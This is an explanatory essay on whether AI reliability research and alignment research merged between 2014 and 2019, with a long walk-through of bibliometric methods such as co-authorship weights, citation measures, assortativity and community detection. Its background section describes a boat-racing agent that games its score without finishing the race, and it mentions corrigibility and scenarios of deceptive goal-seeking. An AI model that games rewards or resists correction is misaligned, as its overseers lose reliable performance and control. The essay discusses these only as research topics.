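# Did Reliability and Alignment Research Merge? Co-authorship and Citation Evidence, 2014 to 2019

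## What are reliability research and alignment research, and why ask whether they merged?

Reliability research and alignment research are two bodies of work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave acceptably. "Reliability research" here covers the technical literatures on safe reinforcement learning, robustness and verification. Researchers in these areas mostly take a system's task as given and ask whether the system can carry it out dependably. Alignment researchers start with an earlier question, whether a system, especially a very capable one, pursues what people intend.

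Both fields grew between 2014 and 2019, and by 2019 many writers grouped them under "AI safety". But two fields can share a name without their members writing papers together or reading each other's work. Co-authorship and citation records offer a way to check whether the literatures merged, with people and references moving in both directions, or whether one field mainly recruited people from the other or borrowed its results. The answer affects how to interpret almost any claim about the size or history of AI safety. If the fields stayed separate, counting robustness and alignment papers together overstates how many people were working on alignment.

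### The four literatures

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Some errors are too harmful to make even once, and safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn while keeping within safety limits. For example, a drone might earn reward for fast deliveries. The usual formal treatment, the constrained Markov decision process, adds a cost c of one for each collision. The drone then looks for the policy (its rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ r_t], subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d, where d is the average number of collisions per flight that the designer will tolerate. This constraint applies to the final policy and doesn't by itself prevent collisions during training, so "safe exploration" became a separate problem. The mathematics dates from well before 2014. Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained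 Markov decision processes appeared in 1999, and Javier García and Fernando Fernández published a long survey of safe reinforcement learning in 2015. The work is still mathematical. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found that this literature leans towards well-defined questions such as stability and constraint satisfaction, and that most of its studies test their methods in simulation.

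Robustness is a system's ability to keep working on unusual, shifted or deliberately hostile inputs. In a well-known example from the end of 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. People could not see the change, but the image classifier they attacked then labelled the animal a gibbon with more than 99% confidence. Szegedy and other colleagues had reported such "adversarial examples" in deep neural networks a year earlier. Statisticians had studied robustness to outliers and noisy data for decades, but in 2014 research on hostile inputs to deep networks was just starting.

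Verification means proving or systematically testing that a system meets a stated property. In 2017, for example, Guy Katz and colleagues checked properties of neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A proof covers every encounter that fits this description, while testing even a million of them would leave gaps. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that the verification of AI systems grew out of the verification of software and hardware. In 2014 it had barely moved beyond those areas. A few researchers had verified very small neural networks, but the large networks then transforming image recognition were far too big to verify.

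Alignment research deals with a failure that none of this catches. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent outscored human players without ever finishing the race, by circling a lagoon and hitting the same few targets as they reappeared. It was pursuing the score, which was a poor stand-in for what its designers wanted. Nothing had broken, and no hostile input was involved. In 2014 most people who worked explicitly on this problem were thinking about far more capable systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit organisation, had turned from public outreach to formal mathematics in 2013, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post that lists 323 dated events in the field's history. Its early topics included corrigibility, the question of how to design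 an agent that doesn't resist correction or shutdown.

The fields already overlapped in 2014. One approach to alignment is reward learning, in which a model learns both "what its objective should be", as CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* puts it, and how to meet that objective. Reward learning descends from earlier work in ordinary machine learning, the inverse reinforcement learning of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Later writers have defined the fields in ways that largely remove the boundaries between them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to sample alignment papers from four sub-areas, one of which is robustness. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, put formal verification and corrigibility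 into one list of safety keywords. That is reasonable for their purposes, but anyone who starts from such a list will find the literatures together because the list already combines them. Keeping the four definitions separate leaves the question open, though it requires some arbitrary decisions about individual papers.

### Why 2014 to 2019

In 2014, machine-learning researchers were absorbing the first papers on adversarial examples in deep networks. That summer, in an unrelated development, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI far beyond human ability could be catastrophic unless people solved the problem of controlling it beforehand. Reliability and alignment research had few ties at the time, which makes 2014 a good starting point for studying whether they merged.

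The two groups soon had occasions to meet. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI. The accompanying research agenda, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, had the words "robust" and "beneficial" in its title and discussed verification alongside the control of advanced systems. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, then increased its spending on technical safety, which *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts at $1.19 million in 2015 and $43.2 million in 2017, though $30 million of the later figure was a single grant to OpenAI. Such funding can draw people into a field, but it can also give them a reason to describe work they were already doing in the field's terms, and the two are easy to confuse when counting papers.

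The International Conference on Machine Learning hosted a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in 2016. By 2019 two other major conferences, AAAI and ICLR, each had a workshop with safety in its title. ICLR's was called "Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance", the same three headings DeepMind researchers had used to divide the subject the year before. Specification is close to what alignment researchers study, so the organisers were presenting reliability and alignment as parts of one subject. This doesn't show whether the participants cited one another afterwards.

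Stopping in 2019 also excludes the period from 2020 on, when alignment researchers turned increasingly to large language models and the field's people, methods and funding changed too. A 2023 paper that ties robustness closely to alignment is weak evidence of whether the two were closely tied in 2017.

### Two accounts of where the field came from

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh place AI safety within ordinary safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combine AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. They then sorted the remaining papers by the risk each addressed and the method it used. The concerns they found have counterparts in older disciplines. Keeping an agent within constraints resembles control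 theory, consistent performance under noise resembles reliability engineering, and defence against adversarial attacks resembles cybersecurity. They conclude that AI safety extends a long tradition, and that treating it as a project about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) excludes researchers who come to it from elsewhere. They say they don't mean to diminish work on existential risk.

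Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make no predictions about co-authorship or citation networks, so the following expectations are inferred from their account. If alignment research grew out of safety engineering, its papers should cite control theory, verification and robustness from early on. Some alignment researchers should have previously published reliability papers, and there should be no visible moment when a separate alignment community joins the rest. This fits fairly well with their observation that earlier work on training safer agents responded mainly to technical problems in reinforcement learning, while more recent studies explicitly address how to match machine rewards to human goals.

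Similarity between two fields doesn't show that one grew out of the other. Someone could arrive at corrigibility without reading any control theory, and the two subjects would look just as alike. The search terms matter too, since a search for "robust" will return robustness papers whatever field they were meant to contribute to. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review leaves out online forums and most preprints, where a good deal of early alignment writing appeared, but this gap makes the review less useful for tracing origins.

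Roytburg and Miller tell a different story. On their account AI safety begins with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who both wrote about the existential risk from AI that surpasses human abilities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, then turned these concerns into a technical agenda with five problems:

- avoiding negative side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal;
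- avoiding reward hacking, where an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when checking all its work would cost too much;
- safe exploration;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions that differ from those in training.

Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made existential risk a priority. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* likewise calls the ideas of effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly to what people should do now) and existential risk foundational to the field. It also describes overlapping communities that merged, but these are the communities that those ideas drew together, and they do not include robustness and verification researchers.

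If this history is right, the co-authorship and citation records should show alignment research starting as a small cluster with its own authors and references. Ties to reliability research would appear late, around 2016, and run through a few papers. Alignment researchers would probably cite robustness results and attract people who had worked on them, while reliability researchers cited little alignment work in return. The two fields could still have merged later if enough reliability researchers adopted the alignment agenda as their own, but the records would then have to show a change between 2014 and 2019.

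The list of five problems is a weak point in this history. Roytburg and Miller trace three of them back to the philosophers: side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking, and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence. They don't trace safe exploration or distributional shift to the philosophers, and reliability researchers were already studying both. So part of the agenda in the paper that supposedly carried philosophy into engineering seems to have come from engineering itself. The history is also only a short background passage in a study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, and Roytburg and Miller don't test it.

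The two accounts are partly about different things, so both could be accurate. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe a body of problems and methods, while Roytburg and Miller describe a group of people and the ideas that motivated them. The accounts differ on the timing and direction of ties, which bibliographic records can show.

### What evidence exists

No published study seems to have measured ties among these four literatures from 2014 to 2019. Several come close, but each falls short in a different way.

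Roytburg and Miller's network study is the most thorough, and it finds that two communities, safety and ethics, seldom write together. But its papers date from 2020 to 2025, and it places robustness, verification and alignment all on the safety side, so it can't show whether there is a gap among them. *What Holds AI Safety Together*, a forum post by social-science doctoral students, covers more of the period from 2014 to 2019, with co-authorship networks for 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon, and they group authors by the kind of institution that employs them, not by literature. They decided against adding citations, partly because a citation can signal approval, criticism or neither.

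CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, comes closest to dividing the research correctly. Its analysts used clusters of papers that cite one another to study robustness, interpretability (making a model's workings understandable) and reward learning separately. Robustness would be a reasonable proxy for one reliability literature, and reward learning for one strand of alignment research. But CSET has no category for verification, and it took its three areas partly from DeepMind's 2018 scheme, which already treated them as branches of one subject.

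Studies of publication counts and vocabulary bear less directly on the question. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, analysed 608 Scopus records containing the phrases "AI safety" or "safe AI". Only about one in nine dates from 2014 to 2019, and robustness papers that use neither phrase are missing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed the texts of 3,550 papers, again to compare safety with ethics. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they had to extend their earlier collection with papers from 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. Any direct study would face the same difficulty, because choosing which laboratories and researchers to include already means deciding who belongs to the field.

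The remaining source is the papers themselves. The bylines and reference lists of the leading work from 2014 to 2019 show who wrote with whom and whom they cited. This evidence covers the right years and literatures, but the sample is small and hand-picked.

Even a complete co-authorship and citation network couldn't show whether the ideals behind two research communities' work conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that Roytburg and Miller's evidence that two communities are insular can't settle this question. Evidence of close ties can't settle it either, since people can write papers together for years while disagreeing about what the work is for.

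## How are ties between research fields measured from papers?

To measure the tie between two fields, an analyst assigns each paper to a field, decides what counts as a link, and counts the links between the fields. Interpreting the count is harder because a large field attracts many citations simply by having many papers. The analyst therefore also needs to estimate how many links would occur by chance.

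### Co-authorship

In a co-authorship network, each author is a node, and a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. Studies usually assign authors a field based on their papers, so someone with three robustness papers and none on alignment counts as a robustness author. People who publish in both fields don't fit a single field, so Roytburg and Miller put them in a separate "mixed" category, which in their data held 51% of the authors with at least two papers. These people are the most likely to connect two fields, so how a study treats them can matter as much as how it counts links.

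A joint paper is good evidence of a working relationship if it has two authors, and much weaker evidence if it has fifty. The physicist Mark Newman tackled this problem in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, a study of co-authorship in physics, biomedicine and computer science. One paper in his data had 1,681 authors. Even a paper with 1,000 authors would add 499,500 lines to the network, and it is unlikely that all of those pairs know each other. His remedy gives the tie between authors i and j the weight

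w_ij = Σ_k 1/(n_k − 1),

where the sum runs over the papers k that both of them wrote, and n_k is the number of authors on paper k. Two people who have written a four-author paper, a two-author paper and a three-author paper together have a tie of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6, or about 1.83. In effect, each author divides one unit of attention per paper equally among the co-authors. The weights of all of an author's ties therefore add up to the number of joint papers that author has written. Newman called this a rough approximation, since people spend more time with some co-authors than with others. It has caught on anyway, and *Tie Strength Distribution in Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2014) describes it as a widely accepted standard.

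The choice of weights can change the answer a lot. Suppose ten papers have two authors each, both from the same field, and another paper has twenty authors, ten from each of two fields. The twenty-author paper creates 190 ties, 100 of them between fields. If every tie counts equally, half of all ties are cross-field. With Newman's weights, the share falls to 26%. Only one of the eleven papers has authors from both fields, so an analyst who reported just the 50% could mistake a single large collaboration for a merger.

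Analysts often simplify a network by deleting its weakest ties. *Tie Strength Distribution in Scientific Collaboration Networks* covers four networks, three from physics and one from network science. Removing strong ties broke these networks apart faster than removing weak ones, which suggests that deleting weak ties does little harm to a network's overall structure. But it could hide early links between reliability and alignment research, because the first contacts between two fields will often be a single paper with many authors, and a threshold would delete the weak ties that such a paper creates.

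Co-authorship reflects change fairly quickly because a joint paper creates a tie as soon as it appears, perhaps a year or so after the work began, whether or not anyone else has responded to it. But a researcher who moves from robustness to alignment and writes alone there creates no tie. Ties also never disappear from a network that accumulates papers over the years, so trends are easier to see in separate networks for each year or for a short moving window.

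### Citations, shared references and co-citation

Reference lists can link papers in three ways. Direct citation links the citing paper to the cited one. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same work, and co-citation links two papers when a third paper cites both.

Suppose a 2018 survey cites a 2016 paper on adversarial examples and a 2016 paper on reward hacking. Direct citation links the survey to each paper. Co-citation links the two older papers to each other, although their authors may never have read one another's work. Co-citation therefore measures which papers later writers consider related. A few surveys that group both topics under "AI safety" could link robustness to alignment without any change in how researchers in either field worked.

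Bibliographic coupling measures shared background, which also doesn't show that the authors knew of each other's work. A paper on safe exploration and a paper on reward learning might both cite a well-known paper on agents that play Atari games. Coupling would link them, though they share only a standard method. Direct citation at least shows that the citing authors knew of the other paper and thought it worth mentioning. It is also the only one of the three measures with a direction, which is needed to tell whether one field borrows from the other or the borrowing goes both ways.

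Direct citation, bibliographic coupling and co-citation also register change at different speeds. Boyack and Klavans (2010), in *Co-Citation Analysis, Bibliographic Coupling, and Direct Citation*, illustrate this with a toy dataset of five recent articles that nobody has cited yet and four older ones. Using only references within the dataset, direct citation sorts eight of the nine articles into groups. Coupling groups only two recent articles that cite the same older one, and co-citation groups only two older articles that the same recent one cites. When references to work outside the dataset are also counted, coupling groups all nine. An analyst who discards outside references, as one might when studying two particular fields, therefore loses much of the information that coupling depends on.

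A paper's reference list doesn't change after publication, so coupling can place a paper on the day it appears. Co-citation ties form only once later papers cite it, and they keep changing for years. A 2023 paper that cites two 2016 papers creates a co-citation tie between them, so a study of 2014 to 2019 has to exclude citing papers published after 2019 to avoid counting ties formed later. With direct citation, a new paper is linked at once to the papers it cites, but not yet to any that cite it. Boyack and Klavans note that analysts need a very long span of years to collect enough direct links for clustering.

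Raw counts of shared references favour papers with long reference lists. The usual correction, the cosine, divides the number of shared references by the square root of the product of the two lists' lengths. If two papers have 20 and 45 references and share six, their cosine is 6/√(20 × 45) = 0.2. If the second paper is instead a review with 245 references, six shared references give only 0.09. Boyack and Klavans report having found in earlier work that corrected measures of this kind produced more accurate maps than raw counts.

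### Which citation method groups papers best?

Boyack and Klavans compared the methods on 2,153,769 biomedical articles from 2004 to 2008. No official list of the true groupings exists, so they devised two tests of accuracy. One scored how similar the wording was within each cluster, and the other scored how far articles that acknowledged the same research grant ended up in the same clusters. Bibliographic coupling was slightly more accurate than co-citation on both tests, and direct citation was the least accurate "by far". A hybrid that combined coupling with the words in the articles did better still. The wording test favours a method that uses wording, but the hybrid also scored best on the grant test.

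Five years later, the same two researchers got the opposite result in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* (Klavans and Boyack, 2015). Their standard was a set of papers, nearly half of them reviews, that each had at least 100 references. They assumed that a good grouping would put each paper's references into few clusters, and found that direct citation did this better than bibliographic coupling or co-citation.

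The studies disagree partly because they were trying to map different things. Klavans and Boyack distinguish between a research front and a taxonomy, following Derek de Solla Price, an early historian of scientific publishing. A research front is the small body of recent papers that people are currently building on, and it can change greatly from year to year. A taxonomy is the stable structure that covers a topic's whole history. Direct citation suits a taxonomy because it follows links back through time, but a five-year window excludes many of those links. The 2015 test may also favour direct citation because it gives higher scores to methods that group papers with the works they cite, and direct citation uses those same links.

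Because 2014 to 2019 is a short window, the 2010 result is more relevant. Coupling, perhaps with text added, would probably sort these papers into topics better than direct citation. But both studies cover other literatures, and a fast-moving part of computer science that relies heavily on preprints may behave differently from biomedicine. Sorting papers also doesn't measure exchange between the groups, so a sensible study might use coupling and text to sort the papers, then count direct citations to see how much each group cites the other.

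### Comparing the count with chance

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 papers, 100 in field A and 900 in field R. (A could stand for alignment and R for reliability, but the numbers are invented.) Papers in A make 1,000 citations to papers in the corpus, and 300 of these (30%) go to R. Papers in R make 9,000, and 90 of these (1%) go to A. From these percentages, A appears to rely heavily on R, while R's authors seem barely aware of A.

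But R has nine-tenths of the papers. If everyone chose references at random from the corpus, 900 of A's 1,000 citations would go to R, and 900 of R's 9,000 would go to A.

| Citations | Observed | Expected from size alone | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to R | 300 | 900 | 0.33 |
| R to A | 90 | 900 | 0.10 |
| A to A | 700 | 100 | 7.0 |
| R to R | 8,910 | 8,100 | 1.1 |

Both cross-field ratios are far below 1, so each field cites the other much less than the other's size would predict. Relative to chance, A cites R at about three times the rate that R cites A, a much smaller gap than the thirtyfold difference between 30% and 1%. R's ratio for citing itself is 1.1, close to the 1.11 it would have reached if all 9,000 of its citations had gone to its own papers. A dominant field can't cite itself much more than chance predicts, so its self-citation ratio is a poor guide to how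 closed it is.

### Homophily, assortativity and modularity

Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same field:

H = (ties within fields) / (all ties).

In the example, homophily is (700 + 8,910)/10,000, or 96.1%. Field sizes alone would give 82%, since random citations would include 100 from A to A and 8,100 from R to R. Roytburg and Miller's homophily of 83.1% is striking because their two fields had roughly equal numbers of papers. In a corpus split nine to one, chance would produce about the same figure.

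Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, built the correction for chance into the measure itself. Let e_ij be the fraction of all ties that run from field i to field j. Let a_i be the fraction of ties that start in field i, and b_i the fraction that end there. The assortativity coefficient is

r = (Σ_i e_ii − Σ_i a_i b_i) / (1 − Σ_i a_i b_i).

The first sum is homophily. The second is the homophily expected if ties started and ended in each field as often as they do now, but the starts and ends were paired at random. The coefficient is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess. It is 0 for random mixing, 1 for complete separation, and negative when ties cross between fields more often than expected by chance. It works for citations, which have a direction, and for co-authorship, where a_i and b_i are equal.

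For the invented fields, 10% of citations start in A and 7.9% end there, because A receives 700 from itself and 90 from R. For R, the figures are 90% and 92.1%. The chance term is 0.10 × 0.079 + 0.90 × 0.921 = 0.837, so r = (0.961 − 0.837)/(1 − 0.837) = 0.76. Newman found r = 0.586 for American college football games, where teams mostly play others in their own conference, and r = 0.621 for sexual partnerships by race in a 1992 San Francisco study.

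Newman also estimates the error in r by recomputing it with each link removed in turn and measuring how much it changes. This treats the links as independent, but in a co-authorship network one twenty-author paper creates 190 links at once, so the estimated error will be too small.

A single coefficient r for a whole network can also hide local differences. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five networks, each with 40 nodes and 160 links, that all have r = 0 although ties within them follow quite different local patterns. In reliability and alignment research, for example, reward learning could have mixed freely with safe reinforcement learning while the literature on corrigibility stayed apart, and a single r would average the two. Calculating r separately for sub-areas and for each year would help reveal such differences. *Collaboration in sensor network research*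 (2009) takes the annual approach, reporting coefficients for every year from 2001 to 2007 by authors' university, department, position and country.

Modularity is the numerator of r, the excess over chance before the division. When ties have no direction, a_i equals b_i, and the formula takes the form that *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) attributes to Newman and Michelle Girvan:

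Q = Σ_k (e_kk − a_k²),

where k runs over the groups, e_kk is the fraction of links inside group k, and a_k is the fraction of link-ends attached to its members. For directed citations, a_k b_k replaces a_k². The invented fields have Q = 0.961 − 0.837 = 0.12. This looks tiny next to an r of 0.76, but with one field so dominant, Q could not have exceeded 0.16. Modularity values from corpora with different proportions are therefore hard to compare, and r is the better choice when the fields are fixed in advance.

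### Finding clusters with the Louvain and Leiden methods

Homophily and assortativity need labels, but modularity can also be used without them. An algorithm searches for the grouping that makes Q as large as possible, and the analyst then looks at which papers were grouped together. Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that the search can't just minimise the number of links between groups, because putting every node into one group would leave no such links and be useless. A good division has fewer links between groups than would be expected by chance.

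No known efficient method guarantees the best grouping in a large network, so analysts use shortcuts. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced the most popular one in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, and others later named it the Louvain method after their university town. It starts with each node in its own cluster. For each node in turn, it calculates how much Q would rise if the node joined each neighbour's cluster, and makes the move with the largest gain, if any. It keeps cycling through the nodes until no move raises Q. It then collapses each cluster into a single node, adds up the links between clusters, and repeats the process on the smaller network. Blondel and colleagues tested the method on a Belgian mobile phone network of 2.6 million customers, and the clusters matched the country's language communities.

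Clusters don't always correspond to fields. Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) acknowledged that maximising modularity tends to find clusters even in random networks. When they ran the Louvain method on 2,490 researchers who had cited the original Louvain paper, it found 39 clusters with a modularity of 0.926, a very high value for people who had all used or discussed the same technique. Co-authorship networks consist of teams, which form dense groups whether or not any intellectual boundary separates them. High modularity among safety authors would therefore be weak evidence that reliability and alignment were separate fields.

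In *From Louvain to Leiden*, Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) found a different fault in the Louvain algorithm, one that matters for bridge authors. A single node may connect two halves of a cluster, then move to another cluster as the grouping changes and more of its links fall there. The halves are now disconnected, but the algorithm leaves them in one cluster because moving any single remaining node to a neighbouring cluster would not improve the grouping. In their tests, up to 25% of Louvain clusters were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. A map made this way could put verification papers and alignment papers in one cluster even though the only paper linking them was now in another.

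Traag and colleagues' alternative, the Leiden method, adds a step before collapsing clusters into nodes. Within each cluster, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those with good connections to the rest of the cluster, so a cluster can split into several pieces. It then collapses these pieces instead of the original clusters, so the pieces can separate in later rounds. Traag and colleagues prove that every cluster the method produces is connected.

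A connected cluster can still be too broad or too narrow for the question, and the analyst controls this with a resolution parameter, γ, that multiplies the chance term:

Q = Σ_k (e_kk − γ a_k²).

A higher γ gives more and smaller clusters. Under this formula, two groups score better together than apart whenever γ is below the ratio of observed to expected links between them. In the invented corpus, 390 citations cross between the fields, and the same chance calculation that produced r predicts 1,632, a ratio of 0.24. The fields therefore score better apart at the usual setting of γ = 1, but would form one cluster at γ = 0.2. The mapmaker's choice of γ partly determines whether alignment and robustness share a cluster, and a result is more convincing if it holds over a range of settings.

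Small fields in very large maps have a related problem, the resolution limit. The number of links expected by chance between two groups shrinks as the network grows. If two small literatures each have 1,000 link-ends in a network of a million links, the expected number of links between them is 0.5 (1,000 × 1,000 divided by twice the number of links). At γ = 1, merging them then increases modularity if even one citation connects them.

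Current practice reduces some of these problems. *Documentation* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, describes how ETO uses the Leiden method to sort over 287 million articles into nearly 92,000 clusters. Since December 2025, the network has combined citations with similarity of titles and abstracts. Because the algorithm makes random choices, ETO runs it five times and discards any citation link whose two papers shared a cluster in fewer than three runs. Fewer than 1% of articles now change cluster from one run to the next, though a stable cluster can still be a poor match for a particular field. ETO also dissolves clusters with fewer than 50 articles and moves each article to the remaining cluster it is most strongly connected to. A literature of 40 papers would therefore be absorbed into other clusters and appear to have merged with them.

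### Null models

The "expected" numbers so far came from simple multiplication. When a measure has no such formula, or when analysts want to know how much a result could vary by chance, they generate many randomised networks and compare the real one with them. Roytburg and Miller used two kinds of randomisation, with 1,000 repetitions each.

Label shuffling keeps every link in place and redistributes the field labels at random. If the real network has more within-field ties than nearly all the shuffled versions, the labels are related to who links to whom. In the invented corpus, shuffling would give an average of about 900 citations in each direction, the same as the calculation from size.

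Degree-preserving rewiring keeps each node's label and number of links but changes which nodes it links to. The algorithm picks two links, swaps their ends, and repeats this many times. This accounts for some authors being prolific and some papers being famous. A field with a few very famous papers will receive many citations from everywhere, and rewiring includes that effect in the number of citations expected by chance.

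Roytburg and Miller's results show how much the choice of comparison can change a finding. They found that 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. The figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels and 38.3% with rewired links. The difference from the shuffled networks is statistically significant (p < 0.01) but only about five percentage points, so most of the concentration would be there however the fields were drawn. The 58.0% figure by itself is therefore not enough to show that a tiny group holds the two fields together. For homophily, their text gives p-values but not the percentages that the null models produced, so the size of that effect is hard to judge.

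Neither randomisation accounts for papers being written by teams. In Newman's co-authorship study, people who shared a collaborator had very often written with each other too, partly because a paper with three authors links all three to one another. He compared his networks with a random model that included this effect and found that it explained about half of the pattern. A null model for field homophily could likewise keep each paper's number of authors and reassign the people.

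Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte remark that the choice of null model is open and should depend on what constrains the formation of links. For citations between two fields, degree-preserving rewiring has the drawback that it fixes the imbalance between them. In the invented corpus, A makes 1,000 citations and receives 790. Rewiring keeps both totals, so with only two fields, A's citations to R exceed R's citations to A by 210 in every randomised network, as they do in the real one (300 minus 90). The test can show that the fields are more separate than chance would make them, but not whether the imbalance is surprising, a limitation that label shuffling doesn't have.

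Publication dates also limit citations, because authors can rarely cite work that doesn't exist yet. Suppose that half of R's 9,000 citations come from papers written before anyone had published in A. Only the other 4,500 could have gone to A. If we expect a tenth of those to go to A, the number expected by chance falls from 900 to 450, and the ratio for R citing A doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

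## What would a merger look like in the data, and what would recruitment look like?

Suppose an analyst counts 300 citations between alignment and reliability papers in 2014 and 3,000 in 2019. At least five different histories could lie behind that rise:

- merging, in which the two fields come to share authors, references and newcomers in both directions;
- recruitment, in which one field gains people from the other, and the field they leave carries on largely as before;
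- borrowing, in which people in one field cite the other's results without joint work or citation in return;
- relabelling, in which existing work starts to count under a new field's name although its ties have not changed;
- parallel growth, in which both fields expand and the extra ties are only what their larger size would produce.

Alignment research was small and new in 2014, so recruitment and borrowing here mean that alignment recruited or borrowed from reliability research, though the reverse is possible. More than one of these histories could also be true. For example, reward learning might have merged with safe reinforcement learning while alignment researchers only borrowed from verification.

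### What each history predicts

If the two fields merged, citations between them should rise relative to chance in both directions. If alignment recruited researchers from reliability, the rise should be mainly in citations from alignment to reliability, because people who move keep citing what they read before, while their former colleagues have little reason to follow the alignment literature. Borrowing would produce the same one-way pattern without anyone moving. If the fields grew in parallel, the raw counts would rise but the ratios to chance would stay flat.

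One-way citation can persist without leading to a merger. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2007), in *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure*, mapped citations among more than 6,000 journals. They found that citations ran in both directions among physics, chemistry, molecular biology and medicine, but in a one-way pattern from applied fields to the basic sciences.

A few citations in return can also mislead. *Cross-Community Dynamics in Science* (2010) deals with information retrieval (the study of search) and the Semantic Web, a project to make web data readable by machines. It warns that the only work other communities notice in a new field may be a ground-breaking contribution by one of its founders. If nearly all citations from reliability to alignment went to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, reliability researchers might know that alignment existed and little else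 about it. An analyst should also count how many different alignment papers reliability researchers cite.

A co-authored paper is joint if its authors include at least one person from each field. If the fields merged, the number of different people on joint papers should grow with the number of papers. If one field recruited a few people from the other, the same few names should recur, because each recruit writes with several new colleagues. This test only works if the analyst fixes each author's field from their early papers. If the analyst reclassifies a recruit as an alignment author after two years, the recruit's later papers with alignment colleagues no longer count as joint, even though the work is the same.

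In a merger, newcomers (people publishing in the corpus for the first time) should be least bound by the old boundary. A doctoral student who started in 2016 might include a paper on adversarial examples and one on reward learning in the same thesis. Under recruitment, some of the people new to alignment are experienced reliability researchers, while students who enter reliability research learn only its literature. Evidence from newcomers takes time to appear, though. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) compares entering a field to catching an infection with an incubation period, because people need training before they can publish. Students whom a merger attracted in 2017 might have published little by 2019.

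The later work of people who moved is harder to collect but may be more informative. If alignment recruited reliability researchers, they should publish less and less in reliability. In a merger, they should keep publishing in both fields, and some alignment researchers should start publishing in reliability. Relabelling involves no real move, so a verification researcher who starts to describe her proofs as alignment work will have the same co-authors, methods and references as before.

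Finally, the analyst can remove the authors with the most joint papers and count the joint papers that remain. Most should remain after a merger, because many people write them, but few should remain after recruitment, because they depend on the recruits. Roytburg and Miller ran a version of this test on safety and ethics research and found that homophily rose as they removed the best-connected authors.

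| History | Citations relative to chance | Joint papers | Newcomers | Later work of people who moved | After deleting the main bridge authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Rise in both directions | Many different authors, and more each year | Cite and publish in both fields from the start | Continues in both fields, with movement both ways | Most joint papers remain |
| Recruitment | Rise mainly from alignment to reliability | The same few names recur | Students stay in the field that trained them; some experienced reliability researchers enter alignment | Shifts to alignment, and reliability papers dwindle | Few joint papers remain |
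| Borrowing | Rise only from alignment to reliability | Hardly any | Those in alignment cite reliability; those in reliability ignore alignment | Hardly anyone moves | Little to delete, and the citations continue |
| Relabelling | Jump in both directions when the labels change | Existing teams, now counted as joint | Same training and reading as before, under a new name | Same topics and co-authors as before | Most joint papers remain |
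| Parallel growth | Flat in both directions | Rare and scattered | Stay in one field | Hardly anyone moves | Little to delete |

Borrowing is easy to distinguish from recruitment, because only recruitment involves people moving between fields, even though the two look alike in citations. It is also easy to distinguish from parallel growth, which looks similar in co-authorship but different in citations.

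No single measure can distinguish a merger from relabelling if the analyst takes the labels at face value. The invented corpus from the discussion of chance had 100 papers in field A and 900 in field R, each making ten citations. Suppose that 100 typical R papers are now labelled A, and that nobody has written or cited anything new. The relabelled papers still cite R heavily, and the remaining R papers still cite them. About 1,147 of A's 2,000 citations now go to R, and 960 of R's 8,000 go to A, where chance would give 1,600 in each direction. The ratio for A citing R has risen from 0.33 to 0.72, and the ratio for R citing A from 0.10 to 0.60, which would look like a fast merger.

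Relabelling also passes the deletion test, because dozens of existing teams can adopt a new label at once. To detect it, the analyst has to sort the papers again by subject instead of label, or compare the same people's reference lists before and after the change.

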